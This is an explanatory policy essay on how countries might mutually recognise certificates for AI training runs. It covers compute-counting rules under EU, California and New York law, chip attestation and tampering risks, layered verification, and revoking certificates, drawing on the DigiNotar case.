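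AI certification has an advantage over passports because an AI chip can sign its own measurements with a key that its maker certified, whereas a passport chip mostly holds data supplied by the issuing state. If the chip maker is in another country, the state that hosts the data centre can't forge those signatures without extracting a key or getting the maker's help. Checking the signatures and repeating part of the training run both reduce the need to trust the host state, but neither helps with a run that the state never declared.

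| System | Structure | Members | Incentive for a certifier to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic passports | National roots, exchanged directly or through master lists and a directory | 165 issuing states; 110 directory participants in June 2026 | Low, except to give agents false identities |
| EU COVID certificate | National keys shared through a gateway, with EU decisions on outside countries | 76 countries and territories by the end of 2022 | Low for states, which might still overlook fraud to keep travel open; higher for individual doctors and pharmacists |
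| US Federal Bridge | Bridge with policy mapping | Roughly a dozen systems connected directly | Low, because a member that fails an audit can lose access |
| EU trusted lists | National lists linked by a Commission list | 30 countries | Low, though a country may supervise its own providers too gently |
| Internet routing certificates | Five regional roots | Five registries, serving tens of thousands of networks | Usually low, but a court or government could order a registry to act against a network |
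| Common Criteria | Mutual acceptance of national certificates up to a modest level | About 30 countries | Moderate, because a state may favour its own companies or conceal a weakness it wants to exploit |
| AI training under an agreed limit | Not yet chosen | None | High, because a false record could hide a run that gives the state a military or economic lead |

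## What must two jurisdictions agree on before they accept each other's certificates?

A regulator can misread a foreign state's signed statement even when that state has no reason to lie. Suppose an operator in Country A reports that a training run used 9 × 10²⁴ operations, and every signature verifies. If A's rules leave out the computation used to generate training data and Country B's rules include it, B's regulator may wrongly conclude that the run was below B's threshold. Officials therefore have to compare the rules behind two labels before using policy mapping to make software treat them as equivalent.

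Two jurisdictions can accept each other's certificates without making their rules identical. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025) describes legal interoperability as a possible "third way" between fragmentation and harmonisation. For training records, this could mean that each country keeps its own law but operators report their figures in a form that both can use.

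### What counts as an operation?

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its parameter count or dataset size, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*.

California's threshold is ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted law, defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same definition. The governor signed that amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

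A run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations falls between the two thresholds. The 10,000 chips in the invented run would take about 87 days to complete it. In the EU, the developer would have to notify the Commission and take on the duties for models with systemic risk. In California and New York, the run would reach only 30% of the threshold, so the model wouldn't count as a frontier model.

A certificate marked only "above the threshold" would therefore mislead one side or the other. If it gives the number of operations and the counting rules, each regulator can apply its own threshold. It also needs a date, because further training can raise the total. If the developer later used another 8 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, the total would rise to 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the two US laws would apply too.

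| | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | Included |
| Generating synthetic data | Included, unless the data is publicly accessible | Not mentioned in the definition |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Developers may leave it out | Not mentioned in the definition |
| Result for a run of 3 × 10²⁵ | Presumed systemic risk | Not a frontier model |

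The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to count, as a general rule, all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. A developer that generates 100 samples of synthetic data and keeps the best 10 has to count the computation used to generate all 100.

How the compute used to generate training text is counted can decide whether a model crosses the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Suppose a developer trains a model with 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and an older model with 230 billion parameters generated 10 trillion tokens of text for the training. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this adds 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations and brings the total to 1.24 × 10²⁵. If the developer kept a tenth of the text and counted only that part, the total would be about 8.3 × 10²⁴, below the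 threshold. The training-run record would therefore have to cover the machines that generated the text, which may be in another country and may appear to be serving ordinary users.

During training, chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. The European Commission lets developers leave this repeated work out of their compute totals, but a counter inside a chip would include it. If the chips recalculated everything, they would do about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, so a run of 3 × 10²⁵ under the EU's rules would show up as 4 × 10²⁵ on the counters. For a run of 9 × 10²⁵, the counters would show 1.2 × 10²⁶, and it isn't clear which figure California would use.

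Number formats are easier to agree on. The Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of its floating-point precision, and the two US laws explicitly include integer operations. But many AI chips can do 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a regulator can't convert chip-hours into operations without knowing the format. The two sides should also agree to count a multiplication and an addition separately, even when the chip does both in one step. If one side counted them as a single operation, it would record a run of 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations as 9 × 10²⁴.

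The EU also allows an error margin of 30% around the developer's estimate, so an estimate of 8 × 10²⁴ is acceptable even if the developer used 1.04 × 10²⁵. A foreign regulator would want to know whether a figure was an estimate like this or a total from signed chip statements.

Some of the computation behind a model may have been used to train another model or done by another company. For a distilled model, the EU does not count the computation used to train the parent model, so a small model that learned from a very large one may fall far below the threshold. If the provenance record names the parent, a country with a stricter rule can add the parent's computation back.

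Fine-tuning raises the question of who is responsible for the resulting model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies a model normally becomes its provider under the EU's rules only if the change uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is 10²⁵. California's vetoed 2024 bill, summarised in the California State Assembly's *SB 1047*, would instead have set a fixed threshold, covering models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The record should therefore state the computation each company used separately.

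These definitions will probably change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must consider thresholds in international standards and whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. These reviews would be a good opportunity to bring the counting rules closer to the EU's, even if the thresholds stay different.

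### Whose list of approved software?

The count depends on the software that produced it, so the two governments also need compatible reference values. Both would probably start from the chip maker's list for firmware. Agreeing on values for the training software is harder because it belongs to the developer, and B would have to decide whether to accept a version that only A's inspectors have read.

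Small differences between the lists could matter. Suppose a run lasts 60 days and uses 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. For the first 15 days, the chips run a driver that A has approved but B hasn't. If B ignores the statements from those days, it will count only 9.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and the run will appear to be below the EU threshold. B should treat those 15 days as unverified and ask for other evidence.

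One solution is a joint list of approved software versions. Either government could propose a version, and it would go on the list after, say, 30 days unless the other objected. The list would have to show when each version was approved, because a regulator may check a record years after the run. Developers would also need a way to show their code to both sides' inspectors without publishing it.

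### Different cryptography

China has its own cryptographic standards, including SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashes and SM4 for encryption. Western systems commonly use ECDSA or RSA for signatures and the SHA-2 family for hashes. Software that supports only ECDSA can't check an SM2 signature. The same firmware file has unrelated hashes under SM3 and SHA-256, and because both are 32 bytes long, every reference value needs a label naming its algorithm.

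The Trusted Platform Module had the same problem in the 2000s. Its specification relied on RSA and an older hash, SHA-1. In 2007, China published a specification for its own Trusted Cryptography Module, which used Chinese algorithms. The next version of the international module, TPM 2.0, let manufacturers choose which algorithms to use, including the Chinese ones, so they could use the same basic design for both markets.

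An AI certificate format could offer a similar choice, but governments also have rules about which algorithms their officials may rely on. US federal agencies generally have to use cryptography that NIST has approved, which doesn't include SM2. China requires approved domestic cryptography in some important systems. A verifier could add separate ECDSA and SM2 signatures to each result, so each regulator could check the one allowed under its own law.

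This works less well for the chips. A chip that signs only with ECDSA can't produce an SM2 signature, so a Chinese regulator would have to check the foreign signature or trust a verifier that had checked it. Quantum-resistant signatures may not solve the problem, because in 2025 China began looking for its own candidates instead of adopting NIST's.

### Who may verify?

Each country also has to decide whose reports to trust. For ordinary products, governments often rely on *accreditation*, an independent check that a laboratory or auditor is competent to do a particular kind of work. A national accreditation body assesses the laboratory, and a team of peers from other countries assesses the accreditation body.

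Accreditation bodies that pass an evaluation can join a multilateral arrangement and accept one another's decisions. The International Accreditation Forum set up one for organisations that certify products, management systems and people, and a related arrangement covers testing laboratories. Accreditation bodies from both the US and China take part, so the two countries already have a common way to judge whether a laboratory is competent.

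Accreditation is always for a defined task, and nobody seems to have defined the task of verifying a training run. Existing AI certificates don't fill this gap. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers how organisations manage AI, so a company could be certified under it even if nobody had measured its computation. The European Commission says external evaluators of AI models are still developing their field and may use inconsistent methods at first.

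US states have started to address different parts of the problem. California's AI-auditor registry could help a foreign regulator identify an auditor, but registration doesn't prove competence. Illinois will require audits from 2028, which would be much more useful for cross-border certification if they covered the amount of computation than if they covered only safety procedures. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to report how far outside evaluators took part, but it doesn't require an audit.

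### What would a regulator have to accept?

United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026) calls for countries to recognise one another's core safety standards. Developers would keep "governance passports", auditable records of how they trained, tested and monitored their models. Governments would still have to agree on what a regulator must do when it receives a passport.

A mutual recognition agreement can settle this without changing either country's rules. In a common version, each government names laboratories or inspectors in its own territory to test products against the other country's rules, and the other country accepts the results without repeating the tests. A verifier in California could therefore report two totals for the same run, one under the EU's counting rules and one under California's.

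Such an agreement can take a long time to work. In 1998 the EU and the US signed one that included inspections of medicine factories. They had to revise that part in 2017, and the US regulator finished assessing the EU's national inspectorates only in 2019. These were friendly governments with decades of experience in inspecting factories, so rivals would probably need longer to trust each other's inspections of data centres.

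The agreement could give a foreign certificate one of three levels of weight. At a minimum, the regulator would accept that the certificate was authentic. It could also accept the certified total as correct unless it had evidence against it, but decide the legal consequences itself. At most, it could grant automatic approval, which would probably deter many governments. The middle option seems best for the EU's rules, because the Commission can hear arguments against a designation and can designate models below the threshold.

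California already has a procedure for accepting another authority's rules on reporting safety incidents. The state can designate a federal rule that is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" its own. A developer then declares that it will follow the federal rule, and breaking that rule also breaks California's law. If the federal rule stops being equivalent, California must withdraw the designation.

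New York has a similar procedure, but the two states could reach different decisions about the same federal rule. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, while New York gives them 72 hours. A seven-day federal deadline would be stricter than California's but weaker than New York's. Both procedures cover only federal rules, so the states would probably need new laws to accept foreign ones.

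**Liability.** The agreement should also settle who pays if a careless verifier signs a false result, because courts in different countries can reach different answers. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, approved the quality system of PIP, a French breast implant maker that secretly used industrial silicone. A German patient lost her case against the certifier in 2017, while French appeal courts later held it liable to other patients. An AI agreement could name the court that hears such claims and require verifiers to carry insurance. It would be harder to get compensation from a state that had ordered its verifier to lie.

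**Confidentiality.** A regulator may need to see secret code or data before it accepts a result. The EU promises to protect confidential business information that the Commission obtains, and California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. But California's list of who may receive the reports doesn't include foreign regulators. The two governments would need to agree on who can see the evidence, where it stays and whether intelligence agencies can access it.

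Each jurisdiction will want the right to refuse a certificate in an emergency. The Common Criteria arrangement has an exception for national security, and an AI agreement would probably need one too. If the exception were too broad, a government could use it whenever a certificate was inconvenient. A stricter clause might let a regulator suspend acceptance immediately but require it to give reasons within 30 days and allow a joint inspection.

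### Does the EU AI Act already provide for this?

Article 39 of the EU AI Act lets laboratories and other assessment bodies outside the EU do the work of a *notified body*, an organisation that an EU country has authorised to check high-risk AI systems. The outside body's home country must have an agreement with the EU. The outside body itself must meet the EU's requirements for notified bodies, including competence and independence, or show an equivalent level of compliance.

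Article 39 of the EU AI Act doesn't cover checks on general-purpose models. Notified bodies assess some high-risk systems, such as certain biometric systems and AI in regulated products. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, whose developers don't need a notified body's approval before release. A laboratory in Canada, for example, couldn't use Article 39 to certify that a model's training had used fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

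A foreign verifier's report could still be useful. Developers may choose their own method of estimating computation if they document it, so they could submit the verifier's figure as evidence. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. In either case, the Commission could reject the findings. Making a foreign certificate binding for general-purpose models would require a new agreement and probably a change to the law.

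### Certifying a country instead of a training run

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying whole jurisdictions. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards with national regulators, then check whether each country had put the standards into law and could enforce them. Here, "certify" means judging a country's regulation, not signing its cryptographic key.

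In one version of the proposal, a certified country would license three groups:

- developers of models that use more than a set amount of computation, such as 10²⁴ operations;
- companies that use large amounts of computation for training;
- data centres with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips.

National regulators would inspect their own countries' companies. A country without enough experts could ask the international organisation to monitor companies on its behalf, but would remain responsible for penalties.

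Trade restrictions would give countries an incentive to become certified. Members could ban imports of products if any AI in the supply chain came from an uncertified country, and refuse to export AI chips to that country. A stronger version would make enforcing these bans a condition of certification. A country that stopped enforcing them would lose its own certificate, so members wouldn't have to find the political will to punish each violation.

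Trager and colleagues base the idea on aviation, shipping and the rules against money laundering. The US aviation authority, for instance, assesses whether a foreign country can supervise its airlines to international standards. If it can't, the US may stop that country's airlines from operating in the US. China recognises foreign pilots' licences only if the country that issued them applies standards at least as strict as the international minimum.

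These systems have had some success. The share of countries complying with the 40 recommendations against money laundering rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. However, Trager and colleagues acknowledge that money laundering itself is hard to measure, so the figures are better evidence that countries changed their rules than that they reduced laundering.

Certifying a jurisdiction takes one decision that covers every developer in it. The certificate can also cover things a training-run record leaves out, such as security and release decisions. But a foreign regulator learns little about any particular run, and if the national regulator misses a forbidden run, the country's certificate will make it look acceptable. With individual records, the foreign regulator can reject one run without punishing every company in the country.

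The two approaches could work together. A country could need certification before the shared root certifies its national authority, or before another state issues a cross-certificate. Operators in that country would still have to produce records of their runs. The proposal by Trager and colleagues already needs some such evidence, because national regulators would check that a project ran on the hardware its developer had declared. Importers would also need provenance records to find out which country a model came from.

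The proposal has several difficulties:

- **Powerful states disagree.** Nuclear powers share an interest in preventing other countries from getting nuclear weapons, but they have less in common on AI regulation. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries. This might persuade those countries to join, but other members may see it as unfair.
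- **Inspections could leak secrets.** Keeping company inspections in national hands would limit what the international organisation learned. It could also accept a proposed standard without hearing all the technical reasons for it, or restrict sensitive briefings to a few trusted officials. Trager and colleagues admit that states would still withhold some useful information. National inspections also require other countries to trust the local regulator, which is exactly what rivals may be unwilling to do.
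- **The strongest version could collapse.** If a large market left, other countries would have less reason to keep the trade bans, and some might leave too. Trager and colleagues accept that this could weaken the agreement or end it.
- **Trade law might forbid the restrictions.** Trager and colleagues think it would probably allow them, because there are exceptions for safety and essential security. A country would still have to avoid using safety as an excuse to protect its own companies.
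- **Military AI is outside the scheme.** Trager and colleagues argue that civilian rules are more urgent and easier to agree, and could provide experience for later military agreements. That is a reasonable order for regulating commercial models, but it would leave the most worrying runs outside an agreement between military rivals.

A smaller group of allies could start faster and share more information, though countries outside it might not regard its standards as legitimate. Trager and colleagues say such a group could coexist with a broader one, with basic standards for everyone and stricter ones for the allies. The allies could then accept one another's full training-run records while exchanging only a few agreed facts with other countries.

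## When is a valid certificate wrong, and how is it withdrawn?

Two jurisdictions can agree on counting rules, approved software and verifiers, and still accept false certificates. A regulator's software checks signatures, dates and limits, so it will accept a false training-run record if the operator signed it with a properly certified key. The damage depends on where in the system the failure began.

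| Where the failure enters | What becomes doubtful | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| One chip's key | That chip's statements (1,440 of the 14.4 million in the invented run) | A verifier, if the chip reports from two places or claims more work than it could do |
| The chip maker | Every chip whose certificate depends on the stolen or misused key | The maker's staff, or anyone who can compare the chips in use with sales records |
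| A verifier | Every result it has signed | A second verifier that rechecks the original evidence |
| A national authority | Records from all operators and developers in the country, and models that others built on theirs | Its staff, foreign inspectors and intelligence agencies |
| The shared root | Every member's certificates | A member that finds an unfamiliar authority certified in its name |
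| Chips that never attested | No single certificate, but any claim that a site or country did no other large run | Intelligence agencies, inspectors, power companies and people who work at the site |

Fraud usually casts doubt on genuine certificates too. If a thief used a factory's key to certify ten chips that don't exist, every chip from that factory would become suspect unless the maker had a reliable list of the real ones.

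If someone stole the shared root's key, the 42 authorities directly below it could confirm their public keys to one another in person, and a new root could certify the same keys. A flaw that exposed the key in every chip of one model would be much harder to fix. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million NVIDIA H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Regulators would be tempted to keep accepting the flawed chips and rely more on other evidence.

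### What if the owner attacks the chip?

Researchers with physical access have recovered attestation keys from current server hardware. Anyone who has such a key can sign false statements in the chip's name, and the signatures will pass every check.

Commercial attestation, including NVIDIA's, mostly assumes that the machine's owner won't attack the hardware. Under an international agreement, the owner is the party being checked, and it may have months alone with the machines. Sokolov says that when software reports on itself, "the witness is also the suspect". Hardware attestation is meant to solve this problem, but it fails if the owner can get access to the key.

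The industry's security record gives little reason for confidence. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies became known in 2024. Hardware-security academics also told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to test their products.

Ansari divides possible attackers into three classes:

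- **Companies** that want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties. They would mostly attack the software, and existing protections such as signed firmware could in principle stop them.
- **Well-funded groups outside government**, working in countries that leave them alone. They could physically attack selected chips, but not on an industrial scale.
- **States** with specialised semiconductor laboratories. They could defeat the protection on individual chips, but doing this to thousands would be implausibly expensive. Ansari thinks a compromised supply chain is the more serious threat, because a hidden change made during design or manufacture could affect a whole production run.

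He concludes that chips don't need to be tamper-proof. For the first two classes, cheating only has to cost more than complying. For states, the aim is for an attack to leave evidence that can be found later. He compares this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. A seal can't stop a government from opening a nuclear store, but inspectors can see from the broken seal that somebody opened it.

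This argument is fairly strong for large violations. In the earlier example, the operator had to hide 52% of its chip-hours to get below the EU threshold. If it did this by tampering with 5,200 of its 10,000 chips, and tampering always left a trace, inspectors who examined six chips at random would have about a 99% chance of finding a tampered one. If the operator tampered with only 100 chips, inspectors would have to examine about 300 for a 95% chance.

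The inspectors have to choose the chips themselves, and some examinations would destroy the chip. Looking for evidence of tampering wouldn't reveal a back door built in at the factory, because nobody has altered the chip since it was made. To find one, inspectors would have to compare the chip with a design they trusted. The factory's staff might also report it. A person with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design.

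### Evidence that doesn't depend on the chip

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. They think each could eventually check compliance on its own, although several need technology that nobody has built or thoroughly tested.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what the chips ran | One side may distrust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
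| 2. Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | The best versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| 3. Power meters and other sensors | Signs of work that the declared runs don't explain | Measurements are imprecise, and repeating samples needs trusted computers |
| 4. Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A violator may use a small, loyal team |
| 5. Interviews | Contradictions between people's accounts | Some people lie well |
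| 6. National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Only the first layer depends on signatures from the operator's AI chips. The taps and sensors would probably sign their readings too, but with keys in much simpler devices that both sides had examined.

The layers can interfere with each other. Network taps work only if the traffic is unencrypted or the operator shares the decryption key, and chip makers are starting to encrypt the links between GPUs. That encryption makes the first layer more secure but the second less useful. A tap would also have to sample the traffic, because recording all of it could fill a one-terabyte drive within ten seconds.

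Sensors can show that chips were busy, but not exactly what they computed. If power data let a verifier estimate the work in the invented run to within 10%, the operator could still hide about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, twice the draft treaty's limit on training. Certificates add precision by identifying the code, the data and the resulting model.

Certificates also help other investigators decide where to look. Inspectors can compare the chips in the racks with those in the record. If the power data shows 20,000 busy chips and the certificates cover only 10,000, the inspectors know to ask about the other 10,000. An interviewer can question two engineers separately about a particular day of the run. Without a certificate, the operator could change its account after hearing the questions.

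Interviews and whistleblowers work best when many people know about a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4. If that many people knew about a violation and each had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 76%. With 50 people, it would be about 22%. A government would choose its staff for loyalty and watch them, so the real chances may be much lower. They would also fall if AI systems took over more of the engineering.

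A violator will look for the easiest rule to evade, so the system is about as strong as its weakest part. Once the certificates for declared runs are fairly reliable, improving them further won't help much if a state can train a model in a hidden data centre. The money would then be better spent on finding undeclared chips.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues also recommend combining methods because each has weaknesses. They distinguish unilateral methods, such as satellite images, from cooperative ones, in which a state helps to prove its own compliance. Certificates are a cooperative method, so they only work while states continue to participate. They judge that states can't verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort.

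### How do you withdraw a signature?

To withdraw a certificate, an authority has to either tell regulators to stop accepting it or let it expire, because nobody can erase it from every computer that holds a copy.

The oldest method is a **revocation list**, a signed list of the serial numbers of withdrawn certificates. A regulator can download it and check certificates offline. If the authority publishes a list every day, the regulator may accept a withdrawn certificate for up to a day. If a shared root signed lists only at quarterly ceremonies, that delay could reach three months, so its key holders would need an emergency procedure.

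An **online check**, like the one NVIDIA offers for its chips, can give a more current answer, but it reveals to the authority which certificate the regulator is examining. If Country B's regulator checked an operator in Country A this way, A would learn about B's investigation. The regulator must also decide what to do if it gets no answer. If it accepts the certificate, an operator can easily defeat the check by blocking the connection, but if it rejects the certificate, a technical fault can stop all business.

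Neither method works if the accused authority controls what is reported. A's national authority can revoke a dishonest operator's certificate, but it won't announce that it is dishonest itself. That announcement has to come from the root or from the states that recognise A.

**Short-lived certificates** make most withdrawal announcements unnecessary. If an operator's certificate lasts a week, the authority can simply refuse to renew it. The training record will outlast the certificate, so it needs an independent time stamp.

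Short certificate lifetimes are riskier at higher levels of the hierarchy. In the invented hierarchy, the root renewed each authority's certificate every two years, which meant signing 21 certificates a year. Quarterly renewal would raise that to 168, which is still easy. But under a 5-of-7 threshold, any three states could then shut down the whole system within three months by refusing to sign. With two-year renewal, they would have to keep refusing for up to two years.

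### How DigiNotar lost its authority

DigiNotar was a private Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, legally binding signatures and government services. Browsers around the world accepted its website certificates. It issued some of its other certificates under a separate root belonging to the Dutch state, so its security failure in 2011 involved both the company and the government.

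The security company Fox-IT investigated the attack and reconstructed it in its final report, *Black Tulip* (2012). An intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the break-in on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and thought it had contained the problem. On 28 August, someone publicly posted one it had missed, a false certificate for Google's websites. Attackers had used it for weeks to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, almost all in Iran.

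*Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises DigiNotar for not immediately telling its customers or the authorities about the attack. The public learned about it 40 days after the company did.

Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but couldn't rule out more. The intruder had compromised all eight servers that managed DigiNotar's certificate authorities. The logs were generally on the same servers, and somebody had tampered with them. The intruder might also have made certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones, so blocking only the known false ones would not have been enough. Certificate standards required DigiNotar to revoke everything the affected authorities had issued.

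The browser makers didn't wait for DigiNotar to do this. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) says Mozilla removed DigiNotar permanently because it had failed to report the attack, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and attackers were already using them. Mozilla treated another issuer, Comodo, more leniently after a break-in the same year because Comodo had reported the problem immediately and contained it. The difference in treatment gave other issuers a reason to admit their mistakes.

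At first, Mozilla made an exception for DigiNotar's government certificates because the Dutch government's computer emergency team had said they were safe and asked Mozilla to keep accepting them. Within a week, the government withdrew that assessment after an audit, and Mozilla ended the exception. A government that had ordered a false certificate would be much less likely to correct itself so quickly.

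The state could have revoked DigiNotar's government certificates through its own root. A commenter on Mozilla's bug tracker complained that the state hadn't done so and had persuaded Microsoft to delay its update by a week. Mozilla hadn't confirmed either claim. But a government in this position might well hesitate, because revocation would interrupt its own services.

DigiNotar went bankrupt. Its honest customers had to find another supplier, even if their own certificates were genuine.

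### Would a public log have helped?

A transparency log might have limited the damage. It is a public, append-only record, usually built from a hash tree like the one used for training records. An authority submits each certificate to the log and receives a signed receipt. Browsers or regulators then reject any certificate without a receipt.

Google engineers began developing these logs for web certificates after the DigiNotar attack, and Chrome has required them for new certificates since 2018. To use a false certificate for Google's websites today, an attacker would normally have to publish it where Google could see it. Investigators would also have a list of certificates that the attacker couldn't erase, even after erasing the issuer's own records.

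The operator of a log could show different versions of it to different countries. Members can catch this by comparing the top hash of the log's tree, which should be the same for everyone. They could also require receipts from two logs in different countries.

In an AI scheme, Country B could watch the log for certificates in its own name and quickly spot a second "national authority". The log would be less useful against a false training record from a genuine operator, which would look like every other entry. But it would preserve the claim and its date, so the operator couldn't replace the record when new evidence appeared. Publishing only the record's hash would keep the details private.

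### A false run in Country A

Suppose Country A is home to the operator that left 5,700 of its 10,000 chips out of its record to get below the EU threshold. Country A's national authority knows about the omission and signs a false list of the chips at the site. The verifier's checks on the declared chips all pass.

- **Day 0.** The operator signs the record.
- **Day 30.** The developer starts selling the model in Country B.
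- **Day 200.** An engineer tells B's regulator about the missing chips.
- **Day 230.** Power bills and the chip maker's sales records confirm her account.
- **Day 231.** B stops accepting records from A.

B can act this quickly under either system, as long as membership in the shared root doesn't oblige it to accept every valid certificate. Mozilla similarly made its software reject DigiNotar's certificates without anyone else's permission. The two systems differ in what happens when the other states respond.

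| | Shared root with a 5-of-7 threshold | Bilateral recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Who revokes A | Five key holders acting together | Each state that recognises A |
| When it reaches everyone | About day 239, with a week for an emergency signing and a day for the new list | When the last state acts, which may be never |
| If A has allies | Three key holders can keep A certified for up to two years | A's allies keep accepting its records |
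| Models already certified | Members can make one common decision | A model may be acceptable in some countries but not in others |
| If A later reforms | The root signs one new certificate | Each state decides whether to recognise A again |

If 39 states each independently had a 95% chance of revoking A within a month, there would be about a 14% chance that all of them did so. Bilateral recognition lets the fastest state revoke A without waiting for the others, but the slowest state remains exposed until it does the same.

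Each state would also have to block A's key explicitly, because revoking one cross-certificate may leave another route open. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mozilla has distrust for DigiNotar certificates* reports that after Mozilla removed DigiNotar's root, its software could still accept a DigiNotar certificate if another authority had cross-signed it. Mozilla therefore had to add DigiNotar's intermediate certificates to a list of distrusted ones.

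A shared root is faster if the key holders agree. But if A holds one of the seven keys, it needs only two allies to block its own removal. The members could avoid this by creating a separate revocation key that needs four signatures, or by excluding the accused state from the vote and lowering the threshold.

### What happens to the models?

Revoking a certificate doesn't change a model's weights, so the model in Country B would work exactly as before. The regulator would have to decide whether the company could keep selling it.

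Suppose A's authority had approved 60 training runs. Rejecting them all would be simple, but it would punish honest developers and affect anyone in other countries who had fine-tuned or merged those developers' models. Still, it would be naive to accept the other 59 without further checks.

DigiNotar's case suggests using a cut-off date. Mozilla let users override its warning for older certificates but not for those issued after 1 July 2011. The intruder's first known attempt to create a certificate came just after that date. A Mozilla employee warned that dates could be unreliable if the attacker had obtained a certificate that could sign others. Independent time stamps would help with this.

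However, a cut-off date works better for a hacked authority than for one that lied. DigiNotar's certificates were presumably genuine before the break-in. A's authority may have lied about earlier runs too, and a time stamp would give only the date of the lie. The regulator would need evidence from outside A to check those runs.

Some of that evidence may already exist. Neither signatures from foreign-made chips nor reports from a verifier outside A's control depend on A's honesty. The list of chips does, so it should be rechecked first. If 20 runs still looked doubtful, the verifier would need about 120 days to repeat 1% of each on the 1,000-chip cluster described earlier, assuming the runs were as large as the invented one.

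During that time, regulators need more choices than "valid" and "invalid". Sokolov uses "Contested" for evidence that contradicts the expected values and "Expired" for evidence that is out of date or relies on a lapsed key. In this example, the false run would be marked contested. Records that had only lost A's certificate could be marked expired until someone rechecked them. A regulator might let existing customers use those models but stop new sales.

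The members could also withdraw only some of A's powers. If they still trusted A to certify model developers, they could replace its certificate with one that lacked the "training run" label.

### Could states use revocation as a sanction?

Revocation would be an easy way to hurt a rival. With a few signatures, the key holders could shut a country's AI developers out of foreign markets, perhaps during a dispute over trade or territory. They might claim to have evidence of cheating that was too secret to show anyone.

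After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Ukrainian government asked ICANN to revoke Russia's country domains and help revoke the associated website certificates. ICANN refused, saying it had to stay neutral. But some commercial issuers stopped serving sanctioned Russian organisations, and Russia responded by creating its own root for websites. If a shared AI root were used to enforce sanctions, the targeted states could likewise create their own.

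DigiNotar's removal also drew complaints about fairness. One commenter told Mozilla that the same organisation shouldn't act as "judge, jury and executioner". An employee replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's products, and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. That answer is reasonable from a browser maker, but it would be much less persuasive from the operator of a shared root, because a developer whose country had lost its certificate couldn't choose a different regulator.

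Baker and colleagues suggest a gradual response to ambiguous evidence. The verifier could ask for an explanation, investigate the specific problem, demand closer checks in a limited area, and then ask for a temporary pause or impose a partial penalty. For enforcement by technical means, they suggest requiring several parties to approve each action. The members of a shared root could turn these ideas into rules:

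1. Four of the seven key holders can suspend a national authority for 30 days, but must publish their reasons.
2. The accused state can answer the charge and invite a joint inspection.
3. Five key holders must confirm the removal. Otherwise, regulators' software ignores the suspension after 30 days.
4. The accused state can appeal to a panel from countries that hold no keys.

The automatic time limit may protect the accused better than the appeal, because a suspension runs out without anyone's cooperation. An appeal panel can order the key holders to restore a certificate, but it can't make the signature itself, and they may refuse. But a guilty state with three allies among the key holders could wait 30 days and carry on.

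A false accusation would do less harm if the root's key were not built into the chips, because a suspended country could keep its data centres running while it appealed. The country would still lose foreign sales, so the agreement might offer compensation for an unjustified suspension.

### Leaving or being expelled

Expelling a state also harms the other members, because one that no longer benefits from certificates has little reason to keep producing them or let inspectors in. The others would then have to rely on satellites, intelligence and whatever they could learn from chip makers. It may therefore be better to stop accepting a state's certificates while still requiring its reports, at least until the members have given up on bringing it back into compliance.

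A state could also leave the agreement before anyone finished investigating it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, a few months after the US accused it of running a secret uranium programme. That treaty requires three months' notice. An AI agreement could require a year's notice and continue inspections during that year, though nobody could force a departing state to admit the inspectors.

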